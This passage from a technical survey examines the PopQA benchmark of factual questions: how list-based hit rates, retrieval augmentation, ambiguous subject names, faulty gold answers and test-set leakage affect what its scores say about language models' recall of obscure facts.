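| Qwen-8B, TriviaQA | 11.6% | 55.8% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 5 |

The right answer was usually far down the list on PopQA, but often close to the top on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions are mostly about better-known subjects. A beam search with a beam of 50 keeps only 50 first tokens, so it can't produce an answer whose first token ranks lower. For more than a third of Mistral-7B's confident PopQA errors, the right first token wasn't among the top 100, so a list of 50 answers from this search would have missed the right one.

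The two medians for PopQA aren't directly comparable, because Mistral-7B ranks 32,768 tokens and Qwen-8B ranks 151,936. A good rank for a first token can also mean very little, because the token may be a single letter or a common first name that thousands of wrong answers share. On Qwen-8B's confident errors, 39% of the tokens it ranked second to fifth were single characters.

Loose matching makes this problem much worse. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted a hit if any of the top k tokens shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "son" would be a hit for Johnson or Robinson. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama3-8B's hit rate was 17.2% at k = 1, 57.9% at k = 5 and over 80% at k = 50.

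Tao and colleagues interpret these figures as stored knowledge, but chance matches seem to explain many of the hits better. At k = 100, the model scored 90.5% on the best-known subjects and 87.1% on the least known, a much smaller gap than one would expect from a measure of knowledge. On film questions it scored well above the far larger Llama3-70B. Tao and colleagues also blocked the reply "unsure", which their prompt allowed, so that the model had to give its next choice. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 13.6%, but Llama3-70B's rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, so the larger model had sometimes replied "unsure" when its next choice was correct.

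Sok and colleagues tested more directly what a first token's rank means. They gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it, on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third set called WebQuestions. The table shows how often this corrected an error:

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
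| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| beyond 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

An answer whose first token ranks near the top is thus about twice as easy to recover as one far down. But the models completed 30% of the answers whose first token ranked below 1,000. Huang and colleagues treat very low-ranked answers as missing from what the model has stored, but this result suggests that the model has stored some of them.

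Part of the recovery is guesswork, because the first token is a hint. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To separate guessing from knowledge, Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models a wrong first token that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated about as probable as the right one. The models continued more confidently from the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for chance, so they had some information about which token was right, though often not much.

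### Repeated sampling as another way to get a list

Beam search requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their models. Repeated sampling, which Wei and colleagues used to measure confidence, doesn't require them, and it also produces a list if the tester ranks the answers by how often they occur. The hit rate is then the share of questions with at least one correct answer, often called pass@k.

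If each reply has a probability q of being right, the chance of at least one right reply among k is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 1%, this is 39% for 50 replies and almost 100% for 1,000. Sampling therefore rarely produces answers to which the model gives a very low probability. The Yungay answer, at 5.6 × 10⁻³³, would in practice never appear, though it counts as a hit in beam search. A sampled list is stricter in this respect, so a hit rate at k = 50 from sampling isn't comparable with one from beam search.

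Sampling new replies rarely corrects confident errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten new replies to each of 1,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA that the tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly with high confidence. At a temperature of 0.7, a moderate amount of randomness, about 7% of Mistral-7B's replies and 6% of Qwen3-8B's were correct. At 1.0, the shares were 12% and 11%.

Gekhman and colleagues collected 1,000 replies to each of about 1,700 EntityQuestions questions. They chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. On average across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, all 1,000 replies were wrong for 56% of the questions. Some of those facts were still in the models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to judge answers from a model's internal activity, and added the right answer to the list wherever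 the model had failed to produce it. For 9% of all the questions, the classifier scored the added answer above every wrong one.

A right answer on the list is of little use to someone who can't pick it out. Using the gold answer to choose the best of the 1,000 replies would have given 44.3% accuracy. Greedy decoding gave 21.2%, choosing the most frequent reply gave 22.0%, and choosing with the classifier gave 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the right replies the classifier didn't select were lucky guesses, even on these relations.

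## Scores when the model is given retrieved text

Many recent PopQA scores come from systems that search for text before answering. These scores depend on the document collection, the search program and how well the model uses the retrieved text, as well as on the facts stored in the model. A small model with retrieval may therefore outscore a much larger one without retrieval, despite having stored far fewer facts.

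### Telling the two kinds of score apart

PopQA is one of seven question sets that researchers often use together to test search agents, which are models that write their own queries and read the results. The other six are Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. If a paper lists all seven, most of its PopQA scores almost certainly involve search. In a typical setup, described in *Model What Matters* (2026), the agent has up to five turns for each of the 14,267 PopQA questions, and each search returns three documents from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The source can differ even within one table, as in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), which compares systems that use Google Search with others that use the 2018 copy.

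With retrieved text, small models can beat the 35% that GPT-3 scored closed-book. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports PopQA scores for Search-R1, a method that trains models to search by rewarding correct answers. A 3-billion-weight model trained this way scored 40.3% and a 30-billion-weight one scored 46.7%, even though their answers were graded by exact match, a stricter rule than the one used for GPT-3.

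The row labels in a results table usually show which scores are closed-book. In *SOAR* (2026), "Direct Inference" is the closed-book baseline and "Naive RAG" is a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation, or answering with retrieved text. "Vanilla" and "parametric" also normally mean closed-book. The name of a search program, such as BM25, Contriever or E5, means the model received retrieved text.

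A single column can contain both kinds of score. These are some of the exact-match results on PopQA from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Generation*:

| Row | Search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | none | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | apparently none | 30.6% |
| Single RAG | once | 22.8% |
| GRIP, their own system | up to three times, when the model asks | 38.6% |
| R1-Searcher | repeated, when the model asks | 41.6% |

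GRIP's 8-point lead over GPT-4o doesn't show that it has more facts stored. GPT-4o's score is also far below the 69.6% that Chauhan measured, probably largely because answers were marked by exact match, so the marking rule can affect scores as much as the search does.

Even without search, a PopQA score may not measure ordinary recall. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote new facts into the weights of released models. Without retrieved text, the altered models then correctly answered 78% to 88% of the rare-subject PopQA questions that the originals had failed. That score measures how well the facts were written in.

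### What one passage did for GPT-3

*When Not to Trust Language Models* includes an early test of retrieval on PopQA. For each question, a search program picked one passage from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the researchers added it to the prompt. They compared the resulting replies with the closed-book ones.

The table shows the results for GPT-3 davinci-003 with passages from Contriever. The figures in brackets are recall@1, the share of questions in that group for which the passage contained a gold answer:

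| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 24% (0.83) | 10% (0.14) | 34% |
| Wrong alone | 17% (0.88) | 49% (0.11) | 66% |
| Total | 41% | 59% | 100% |

GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the retrieved passage, 10% only without it, and 17% only with it. It therefore scored 34% alone (35% in the paper's text, because of rounding) and 41% with the passage, a gain of 7 points. Always choosing the correct reply when the two differed would raise the score to 51%.

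Wrong passages caused most of the losses. Where the passage did harm, it contained a gold answer only 14% of the time, compared with 88% where it helped and 42% overall. Multiplying each group's share by its recall@1 gives a more direct comparison:

| | Share of questions | Right alone | Right with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains a gold answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Passage doesn't contain one | 58% | 22% | 10% |

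A passage that didn't contain the answer cut accuracy by about half. GPT-3 often took its answer from the passage even when the answer it gave without one was better. Without a passage, it correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of *Black*. When Contriever retrieved a passage about Noel Black, an American director, GPT-3 named him instead.

Some losses were not real mistakes. Given a passage about *The Faculty*, GPT-3 named Elizabeth Avellan as the producer but left out Robert Rodriguez, the gold answer. Some gains were also accidental. A passage about a basketball player called Pierre led GPT-3 to answer the question about the city of Pierre with "the United States", which was marked correct.

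Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. With passages retrieved by Contriever, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo outscored GPT-3 without retrieval, both overall and on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without a passage.

### Searching only when it is likely to help

Mallen and colleagues tried to get closer to the best possible choice with adaptive retrieval, which searches only for subjects below a certain popularity. The procedure has three steps:

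1. Collect two replies to every question, one with a retrieved passage and one without.
2. For each relation, try every popularity cut-off on the 75% of questions used for tuning, taking the reply with the passage below it and the other reply above it. Keep the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy.
3. Apply these cut-offs to the held-out 25%, averaging over the 100 random splits described earlier.

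Suppose a relation has 100 questions in each of three popularity groups. From the least popular group to the most popular, the model answers 10, 30 and 60 correctly on its own, and 40, 45 and 50 with a retrieved passage. It gets 100 right in total if it never searches and 135 if it always does. Searching only for the two less popular groups gives 40 + 45 + 60 = 145, so the popularity cut-off for searching goes between the second and third groups. A relation such as country, which a model can often guess, may need a different cut-off.

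The best result was 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It came from combining Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes a passage and then answers from it. GenRead is still closed-book because it uses no outside text, but it raised GPT-3's accuracy considerably. The 46.5% isn't directly comparable with the 51% derived above, which is the limit for choosing between plain answers and Contriever's. The limit for choosing between GenRead's answers and Contriever's could be higher.

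Adaptive retrieval also saved money. Asking GPT-3 a thousand questions cost $0.46 without retrieved text and $3.08 with a Contriever passage added to each. With BM25 as the search program, GPT-3 needed a passage for only 40% of the questions. Small models gained little from the method because they did better with a passage on almost every question.

A popularity cut-off can also lead to the wrong choice between memory and search for particular facts. In an example from Maekawa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 could recall that George H. W. Bush went to Yale, but the search returned a passage about his presidential library at Texas A&M University, and the model gave that university as the answer. Maekawa and colleagues improved accuracy on WiTQA by up to 10% by basing the choice on counts of both the subject and the subject–relation pair.

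Other systems use the model's confidence to decide whether to retrieve. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes such a rule for multiple-choice medical questions. The model answers once, and if the probabilities of its top two options are close, it answers again with five retrieved documents. This rule needs no page-view counts, but it can't correct wrong answers given with high confidence. That is a serious weakness on PopQA, where instruction-tuned models often give false answers with high confidence.

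### Recall@k, hit rate and MRR for passages

Researchers test the search separately from the model by scoring the ranked list of passages. In work on PopQA, recall@k usually means the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains a gold answer, which is the same as the hit rate at k. In information retrieval more broadly, recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first k. If four passages in the collection answer a question and only one of them is in the top ten, that question scores 1 under the first definition and 0.25 under the second.

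Testers compute the hit rate and MRR for retrieved passages as they do for a model's own list of answers, using the rank of the first passage that contains a gold answer. A hit at k = 10 on a beam search list means that the model produced the right answer among ten candidates, but in retrieval it means only that at least one of the ten passages contains the answer, so it doesn't measure the model's performance. If the model reads only the first three passages, a hit ranked fourth or lower doesn't help it.

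Chance matches are a bigger problem in passages than in answers because passages are much longer. Ten 100-word passages may well contain "actor" or "France" even if none of them is about the subject. Even so, the measure is a fairly good guide to the final score. On WiTQA, Maekawa and colleagues compared whether the top passage contained a gold answer with whether GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The two agreed on 82% to 89% of questions, depending on the search program, and on 93% when the passage had been chosen to support the answer.

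Retrieval also fails when the collection lacks the answer. For *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) built a collection of 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, and tested search on 500 PopQA questions about rare subjects. All three search methods had a hit rate of 0%, whether they returned one passage or twenty. On Natural Questions, the best method reached 38.2% with twenty passages. Pandey attributed the 0% hit rate on PopQA to the size of the collection and left PopQA out of the main experiments.

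The small collection explains a very low hit rate, but an exact zero is suspicious. A random 2% of articles should include the articles on about ten of the 500 subjects, and twenty passages should sometimes contain a common answer by chance. PopQA stores each question's gold answers as a single string, so the test may be looking for the whole string, which no passage would match. Searching for one answer by hand is a good first check after a zero.

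Pandey's main experiments also show why a matching string is weak evidence that a passage is useful. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters got only 14.6% right by exact match on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA that it couldn't answer alone, even when it was given passages containing the gold answer. In the tests by Maekawa and colleagues, even a model with 60 million parameters scored 78.1% with the right passage. Maekawa's team chose passages that supported the fact in question, whereas Pandey required only that the answer appear somewhere in the text. For example, a passage can mention Denmark without saying where Jutland is. Pandey concludes that small models can't use what they retrieve, but some of the failures probably come from passages that don't support the answer.

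### A search program trained for rare subjects

BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Contriever and NV-Embed turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare them. This helps when the passage and the question use different wording, but it can mix up unfamiliar names. For the question "In what city was John XIX born?", Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a different churchman.

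*RPDR* tries to correct this through training. Its makers took the 86,000 PopQA-style samples described earlier, converted the text into embeddings with Contriever, and had a second model reconstruct the text from the embeddings alone. They kept about 22,000 samples that it could reconstruct well and trained Contriever further on those. The table shows the hit rate at 10 on PopQA, by how frequent the subject is:

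| Search program | 10 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

RPDR did best on the rarest subjects, where it scored 74.5% when trained on selected samples. It scored 66.8% with an equally large random selection and 72.1% with all 86,000 samples. Adding a classifier that sent some questions to BM25 instead raised the 74.5% to 79.1%.

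Better search also improved the answers. By exact match, GPT-3.5 answered 22.7% of questions about the rarest subjects correctly without retrieval, 29.7% with Contriever and 41.4% with RPDR. For the most popular subjects, it scored 50.3% without retrieval and 52.1% with RPDR. With BM25 it scored only 42.6%, so poor passages still reduced accuracy in a model newer than davinci-003.

RPDR's advantage depends heavily on the definition of a hit. Its developers repeated the test, counting only the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article as correct. On the rarest subjects, RPDR then scored 74.3% and NV-Embed 71.8%, which cut RPDR's lead from 19.5 points to 2.5. BM25 fell to 54.3%, behind Contriever at 61.2%. RPDR may have learned partly to rank passages higher when they contain the kind of text that answers PopQA questions, which would help it more on PopQA than on other questions.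 The second definition is also imperfect, because the opening paragraph doesn't always state the fact.

### Looking the fact up in a database

KARLA, by Crespin and colleagues, has the highest scores on the 1,399-question subset. It looks up facts in a database called YAGO instead of searching text. KARLA trains a model to write a special token for a relation, such as place of birth, followed by the subject's name. The program then pauses the model, inserts the matching fact from YAGO into the text and lets the model continue. If YAGO has no matching fact, the model answers from its own memory.

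| Qwen3 model | Closed-book | KARLA, empty database | Facts about the subject in the prompt | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.4% | 17.7% | 54.5% | 78.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3% | 21.1% | 55.0% | 79.0% |
| 4 billion | 23.4% | 24.7% | 56.2% | 80.9% |
| 8 billion | 27.3% | 27.2% | 58.7% | 80.6% |

With an empty database, KARLA does no better than the plain model, so the training added hardly any knowledge. The smallest model comes within about 2 points of the largest when both use the full database. The score therefore measures almost entirely whether the system can query for the right fact and whether YAGO contains it.

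PopQA is an unusually favourable test for KARLA. YAGO takes most of its facts from Wikidata, which also supplies PopQA's gold answers, so KARLA is close to looking up the gold answers themselves. Each question is also about exactly one stored relation, and the researchers had replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia titles. KARLA would probably score lower on facts that no database lists or on questions with unclear names.

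In the fourth column of the table, the prompt contained the YAGO facts about the subject, but accuracy was still 22 to 25 points below KARLA's. A further experiment suggests that memorised answers are part of the reason. Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 subjects with those of other subjects, so that Paris might have London's population, and asked about the altered facts. With these facts in its prompt, the 4-billion-weight model gave the altered answer for 89.1% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects, but 77.8% for the most popular quarter. Some of its errors were answers it had memorised. In an ordinary PopQA test, the memorised answer and the retrieved one are often the same, so a correct reply doesn't show which one the model used.

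## Faults in the questions and limits of the score

PopQA marks some true replies as wrong because the question fits several subjects or the gold answers are incorrect or incomplete. A better prompt won't fix this. The score is also limited by what PopQA leaves out, such as languages other than English and longer replies.

### Names that fit several subjects

Each PopQA question identifies its subject only by name. "Who was the director of Black?" refers to an Indian film from 2005, but a Belgian film from 2015 has the same title. A model that names the Belgian film's directors gives a true answer and gets no credit. "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the capital of South Dakota, though Pierre is much better known as a first name.

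*When Not to Trust Language Models* includes other ambiguous questions. The question "What genre is Unknown?" is about a fantasy magazine, but GPT-3 replied that Unknown is not a specific genre of music. The gold answer for Michael Shelley's occupation is "singer-songwriter", so a model that answers "mathematician" is marked wrong, even though that is true of another Michael Shelley. A model that asks which subject is meant is also marked wrong. Ambiguity therefore mostly lowers accuracy and raises the apparent hallucination rate.

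Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8% to 30% of the questions about long-tail subjects in PopQA and two similar sets, WiTQA and EntityQuestions, use a name that more than one subject shares. They used the Wikipedia knowledge graph, a network of subjects linked by facts, to make these questions unambiguous. When they then tested models with and without retrieval, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%.

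The abstract gives that gain as a percentage, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If at most 30% of the questions changed, a rise of 24.7 points over all the long-tail questions would mean that more than four fifths of the ambiguous ones went from wrong to right, which is hard to believe. The figure is more plausibly a relative gain, such as from 40% to 50%, or a gain in points on the rewritten questions alone. In the second case, accuracy over all the long-tail questions would rise by only 2 to 7 points.

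Systems with retrieval gained much more than models answering from memory. This fits the 2022 examples in which a retrieved passage led GPT-3 to a wrong answer, often because the search had found a different subject with the same or a similar name. Ambiguous questions therefore make retrieval look less useful than it is.

The usual fix for an ambiguous question is to add a short description of its subject. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a study of detecting ambiguous questions, had GPT-4o add only what was needed to identify the subject, such as an occupation or nationality, and then had people check every question. Descriptions for PopQA need some care because an occupation would give away the answer to an occupation question, and almost any detail that identifies the right Pierre also hints at the United States.

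Li avoids giving away the answer directly by taking the description from a different Wikidata field, as in "Who painted the 1522 painting 'The Virgin of Carmel'?" But about 30% of the candidate questions for the hardest of Li's seven tiers dropped to the fifth tier once they had a description. Some of the gain from disambiguation may therefore come from the description making the fact easier to recall.

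### When ambiguity looks like an effect of popularity

Shared names lower accuracy more on obscure subjects than on famous ones, because a model usually answers about the best-known bearer of a name. This alone can produce a popularity effect. Suppose a model can recall 60% of the facts about every subject, famous or obscure. If 30% of the obscure subjects share a name with something more famous, and the model always answers about the famous one, it scores 42% on obscure subjects and still about 60% on famous ones. A plot of accuracy against page views would show an 18-point gap, even though the model can recall the same share of facts about both groups. If 8% of the obscure subjects shared a name, the gap would be about 5 points.

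In the 2022 results, GPT-3 scored about 41% on most of PopQA and 19% on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. By the same calculation, losing 30% of its correct answers to shared names would have lowered the 41% to 29%, and losing 8% would have lowered it to 38%. Ambiguity could therefore explain only about 3 to 12 points of the 22-point gap. Even 3 points may be too high, since GPT-3 sometimes picked the right subject, as it did for *Black*.

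PopQA's sampling probably makes ambiguous names more common among its obscure subjects than among obscure subjects in Wikidata, because the sampling rule counts every match for a name.

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) offers a way to separate the effect of ambiguous names from the effect of low popularity. Its AmbER sets group subjects that share a name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the musician, and contain questions whose content shows which one is meant. A question about a musical instrument, for example, would point to the musician. If a model still does worse on the musician, missing context can't be the reason. The sets were made to test search programs, but the same design would work for a closed-book test.

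A tester can also flag every PopQA question whose subject shares its label with another Wikidata item, and recompute the popularity curve without them. Li ran a similar check and flagged 89 of 1,400 questions, nearly all for shared names. Removing them changed the size estimates for individual leading models by less than 5%. But Li had already added descriptions to the Wikidata questions, so the effect on PopQA could be larger.

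Shared names may also interfere with what a model learns. In Li's test of computer scientists with similar citation counts, models recognised 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unusual names. The questions specified the field of computer science, which should have removed some of the ambiguity. A model may store facts about several people under one name, and rewriting the question would not separate those facts.

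### Wrong, outdated and incomplete gold answers

Nobody seems to have published an audit of PopQA's gold answers. Li checked a different set, the Wikidata-based questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, against Wikipedia and other sources, which led to 119 changes: 4 corrected answers, 64 rewritten questions and 51 replacements. Li reports that the audit covered 557 questions, all from the three hardest tiers, but the paper's breakdown lists only 341 Wikidata questions in those tiers. The changes affected 21% of the audited questions if the first count is right, or 35% if the second is. More than half of the changes fixed unclear wording rather than a wrong answer.

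Li also checked about 120 candidate facts to see which kinds were reliable. Three of the kinds also appear in PopQA:

| Relation | Facts that passed the check | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| director | 67% to 100% | several films with the same title |
| country | 75% to 100% | disputed territory, such as a cape in Crimea |
| screenwriter | 50% | author of the original story listed instead |

Wikidata listed the novelist Sakae Tsuboi as the screenwriter of the film *Twenty-Four Eyes*, for example, but Keisuke Kinoshita wrote the screenplay, so a model that correctly names Kinoshita would be marked wrong. The percentages from these checks are rough because the checks covered about ten kinds of fact, or around a dozen facts each. If 6 of 12 facts pass, the 95% interval runs from 25% to 75%.

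When researchers sort questions by difficulty, those with wrong gold answers tend to end up among the hardest. In Li's tiers, corrected questions moved from the seventh to the fifth because some models had already been giving the right answer. PopQA's questions were not chosen because models failed them, so a smaller share may be faulty than in Li's hardest tiers. But as models improve, faulty questions will make up a growing share of the answers still marked wrong.

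PopQA's error rate can't be inferred from audits of other datasets, because accuracy varies too much between them. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked over 1,000 questions from 16 datasets built on databases, not including PopQA. On average, 57% of the datasets' answers were correct, but the figure ranged from 20% for one dataset to about 99% for another. One question asked who was president of Peru "now", and its gold answer was Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

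The answers for most of PopQA's relations are less likely to go out of date. A film's director and a person's birthplace don't change, though someone can take up a new occupation or religion, and a country can move its capital. Models with more recent knowledge lose points when the gold answers are outdated. Refreshing the gold answers from Wikidata would fix those that Wikidata has updated.

Incomplete answers are probably more common. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, estimate that 14.7% of PopQA questions, or about 2,100, have valid answers that are missing from the gold list. This is a coarse automatic estimate, and the missing answers may come from either shared names or incomplete lists. For training questions from other datasets, they used a more careful procedure:

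1. Five models with a search tool each answered a question 16 times.
2. A language model removed answers that meant the same as the gold answer. The researchers also discarded all of a model's answers to a question if it never found the gold one.
3. Four other models judged whether the search results supported each remaining answer, and the researchers kept those with enough votes.

They then trained a model to give every valid answer and scored it with an F1 measure that counts whole answers instead of words. If a question has two accepted answers, a reply that gives only one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67. A reply that gives both and adds two false ones also scores 0.67, so long lists of guesses don't raise the score. PopQA would need complete answer lists before a tester could use this measure.

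Sometimes reliable sources disagree, and no single answer is right. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tests models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which web documents give different accounts, and checks whether a model knows more than one account. PopQA can't measure this, because a model passes by giving any one of the gold answers.

### The highest score a perfect model could reach

Suppose a model knows every fact. Let w be the share of questions with only wrong gold answers, a the share with a valid answer missing from the list, and m the chance that the model gives the missing answer when there is one. If the two groups don't overlap, the highest accuracy it can expect is

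1 − w − am.

With w = 3%, a = 14.7% and m = 50%, the limit is about 90%. This is only an illustration, because 14.7% is the only one of the three figures that comes from PopQA. If a model scored well above the true limit, there would be reason to suspect that it had seen the gold answers, since that is the easiest way to reproduce the wrong ones.

These faults matter more for strong models. GPT-4o scored 69.6% on a sample of PopQA, so 30.4% of its responses were not marked correct. If it gave true but unlisted answers to 7% of all the questions, nearly a quarter of that 30.4% would actually be correct.

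SimpleQA shows how much human checking can help. Wei and colleagues had one person write each question and answer with a supporting link, and a second person answer the question without seeing the first answer. They dropped the question if the two answers disagreed, or if the second person thought the answer could change over time or was open to dispute. The sources also had to come from at least two websites.

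A third person then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic marker rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the marker was wrong in 15 cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions or gold answers that careful checking had missed, a rate of 2.8% (95% interval about 2% to 4%). The most common faults were ambiguous questions, conflicting sources and more than one correct answer.

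A similar check of PopQA could use a random sample. If two people independently researched 300 questions and found 10% faulty, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. They would have to look up each subject's Wikidata identifier to tell a wrong gold answer from an ambiguous name.

### Old page views, English questions and single facts

Because PopQA's page views date from 2022, the link between popularity and accuracy usually looks weaker for newer models than it is. If the 2022 views correlated at 0.9 on the log scale with the views relevant to a newer model, a true correlation of 0.40 between popularity and accuracy would appear as about 0.36. A tester can fetch new figures using the page titles in the file. An average over several years before the model's training cutoff would be better than a single month, since a death or a new film can multiply a page's views for a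 few weeks.

All the questions are in English, so PopQA probably underestimates models with good knowledge in other languages. For example, one question is about the birthplace of Zijah Sokolović, an actor from Sarajevo. A model may have read far more about him in Bosnian than in English, and English page views would also underestimate how well known he is. Translating the 16 templates would be fairly easy, but the names and gold answers need translating too, and many languages change the form of a name within a sentence. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* provides a program that selects subjects by location and popularity in several languages, though it is for testing longer texts.

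PopQA also asks for only one fact per question. Some questions require two, such as the birthplace of a film's director. If a model has a 40% chance of recalling each fact and the two are independent, it recalls both 16% of the time. The figure is higher if a model that knows one fact is more likely to know the other, but a PopQA score doesn't show by how much. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests questions that take several steps and cover both new and long-tail facts.

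PopQA's main finding seems to extend to some questions that require reasoning. Its makers expected popularity to matter for common-sense knowledge too, but left this open. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests models on questions about causes that involve particular people, places or things. It uses the same common-sense rules for well-known and little-known subjects, so the reasoning is equally hard. All the models still did worse on the little-known subjects.

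### When the answers are public

PopQA's questions and gold answers have been online since December 2022, and others have copied them. *ballast evalsets*, for example, lists the questions with their gold answers, alternative names and a few plausible wrong answers. Companies that train models on web text can easily train on such copies by accident.

PopQA tests whether a model has learned obscure facts, so a model can fairly learn from Wikipedia that George Rankin was a politician. If it learns the same fact from a copy of PopQA, its score becomes a poor measure of how well it knows obscure facts outside the test. Liu and colleagues nearly tripled one model's accuracy by training it on the test questions.

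Accidental leakage of PopQA questions into training text would help most with obscure subjects. Twelve copies of a question would raise the number of times a fact appears from 2 to 14, but would make practically no difference to a fact that already appears 10,000 times. Leakage would therefore flatten the popularity curve, which could make it look as if newer models had become better at remembering little-known facts.

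The best test for leakage is a fresh set of questions:

1. Draw new triples from Wikidata for the same 16 relations, leaving out all subjects that are already in PopQA.
2. Match the new questions to the old ones by relation and page views.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on the two sets, using the same prompt and marking rule.

With 2,000 new questions, a gap of 3 points or more between the old and new sets would be hard to explain by chance. It could still come from other differences, such as more ambiguous names in one set, so an older model that predates PopQA should also be tested on both. If only the newer model does worse on the new questions, leakage is the likely reason. Rewording the old questions is a weaker test, because a model that has memorised an item may still answer the reworded version correctly.

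Li says that producing a new question set like the one in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* takes only a few hours of computing, and recommends keeping the questions private. The same paper lists its questions among its public files, so they could leak in the same way.

### Whether short answers predict false statements elsewhere

People rarely ask a model a series of short factual questions, so a PopQA score is most useful if it predicts how the model behaves in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long replies containing many facts.

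*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* provides direct evidence that accuracy on short questions is likely to overstate accuracy in longer replies. Researchers asked models for the same facts both in a short query and as part of a longer one. The models were consistently more accurate in the short form, and where the two results differed, the short answer was usually the correct one.

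When the two results agreed, usually both answers were wrong. Together, these findings mean that short answers predict errors in longer replies better than they predict correct answers. A model that fails a PopQA question will probably also get that fact wrong in a biography, but a model that passes may still get it wrong there.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer replies contained a smaller share of true statements. They tested three explanations and attributed most of the decline to the model running out of facts it knew well, rather than to early errors leading to later ones or to the long text itself.

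A model that can reliably recall only ten facts about an obscure composer could write a short biography without errors, but if a user asks for twenty facts, it has to stop early or invent some. PopQA gives a rough idea of how soon a model will run out of facts, but not of whether it will then stop. The fact lists GPT-5.4 wrote for Giordano and Razniewski suggest that it usually stops.

A reply can give the correct answer and also make false statements. *CommonWhy* checked the factual claims in replies already judged correct and found false ones, especially about little-known subjects. PopQA's scoring would miss these because it checks only for the gold answer.

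Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to natural questions, since they used artificial ones. A tester can adjust for how often users ask about popular and rare subjects by reweighting the scores. If a model gets 80% right on popular subjects and 40% on rare ones, and 90% of its users' questions are about popular subjects, its expected accuracy is 76%. This estimate assumes that users ask for the same kinds of fact as PopQA and word their questions just as unclearly, but users often give more context.

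A model's rank on PopQA is probably more reliable than its score. Across ten open models, Li found that model size explained 90% of the variance in scores on SimpleQA and 99% on *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, two other sets of short factual questions. Both sets must therefore have ranked the models in much the same order. PopQA would likely do so too, at least for models that differ greatly in size.

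Closed-book accuracy predicts much less for models that can search, as KARLA showed when small and large models using it scored nearly the same. Xion and colleagues also found that systems with retrieval were highly accurate when given perfect information, but that fetching more documents didn't by itself improve their results. Finding the right document matters more for these systems than the model's own knowledge, although that knowledge can still help when the search fails.

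### Newer sets of short questions

Later datasets avoid some of PopQA's faults, often by using fewer questions:

| Set | Questions | Check on the answers | Treatment of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (2022) | 14,267 | none described for individual questions | names left as they are |
| SimpleQA (2024) | 4,326 | a second person for every question, a third for 1,000 | each question must have one answer |
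| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) | 1,400 | web checks of the harder Wikidata questions | added descriptions and a search for shared names |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) | 1,094 | comparison with the source documents | several accounts of the same fact |

SimpleQA has the most careful checks, but its writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. Its scores therefore reflect questions chosen to be difficult, and it has no measure of popularity like PopQA's. Li also counts it among the tests on which the best models are approaching the maximum score. PopQA is still better for comparing the same kind of fact across many levels of popularity, and its larger size gives narrower confidence intervals.

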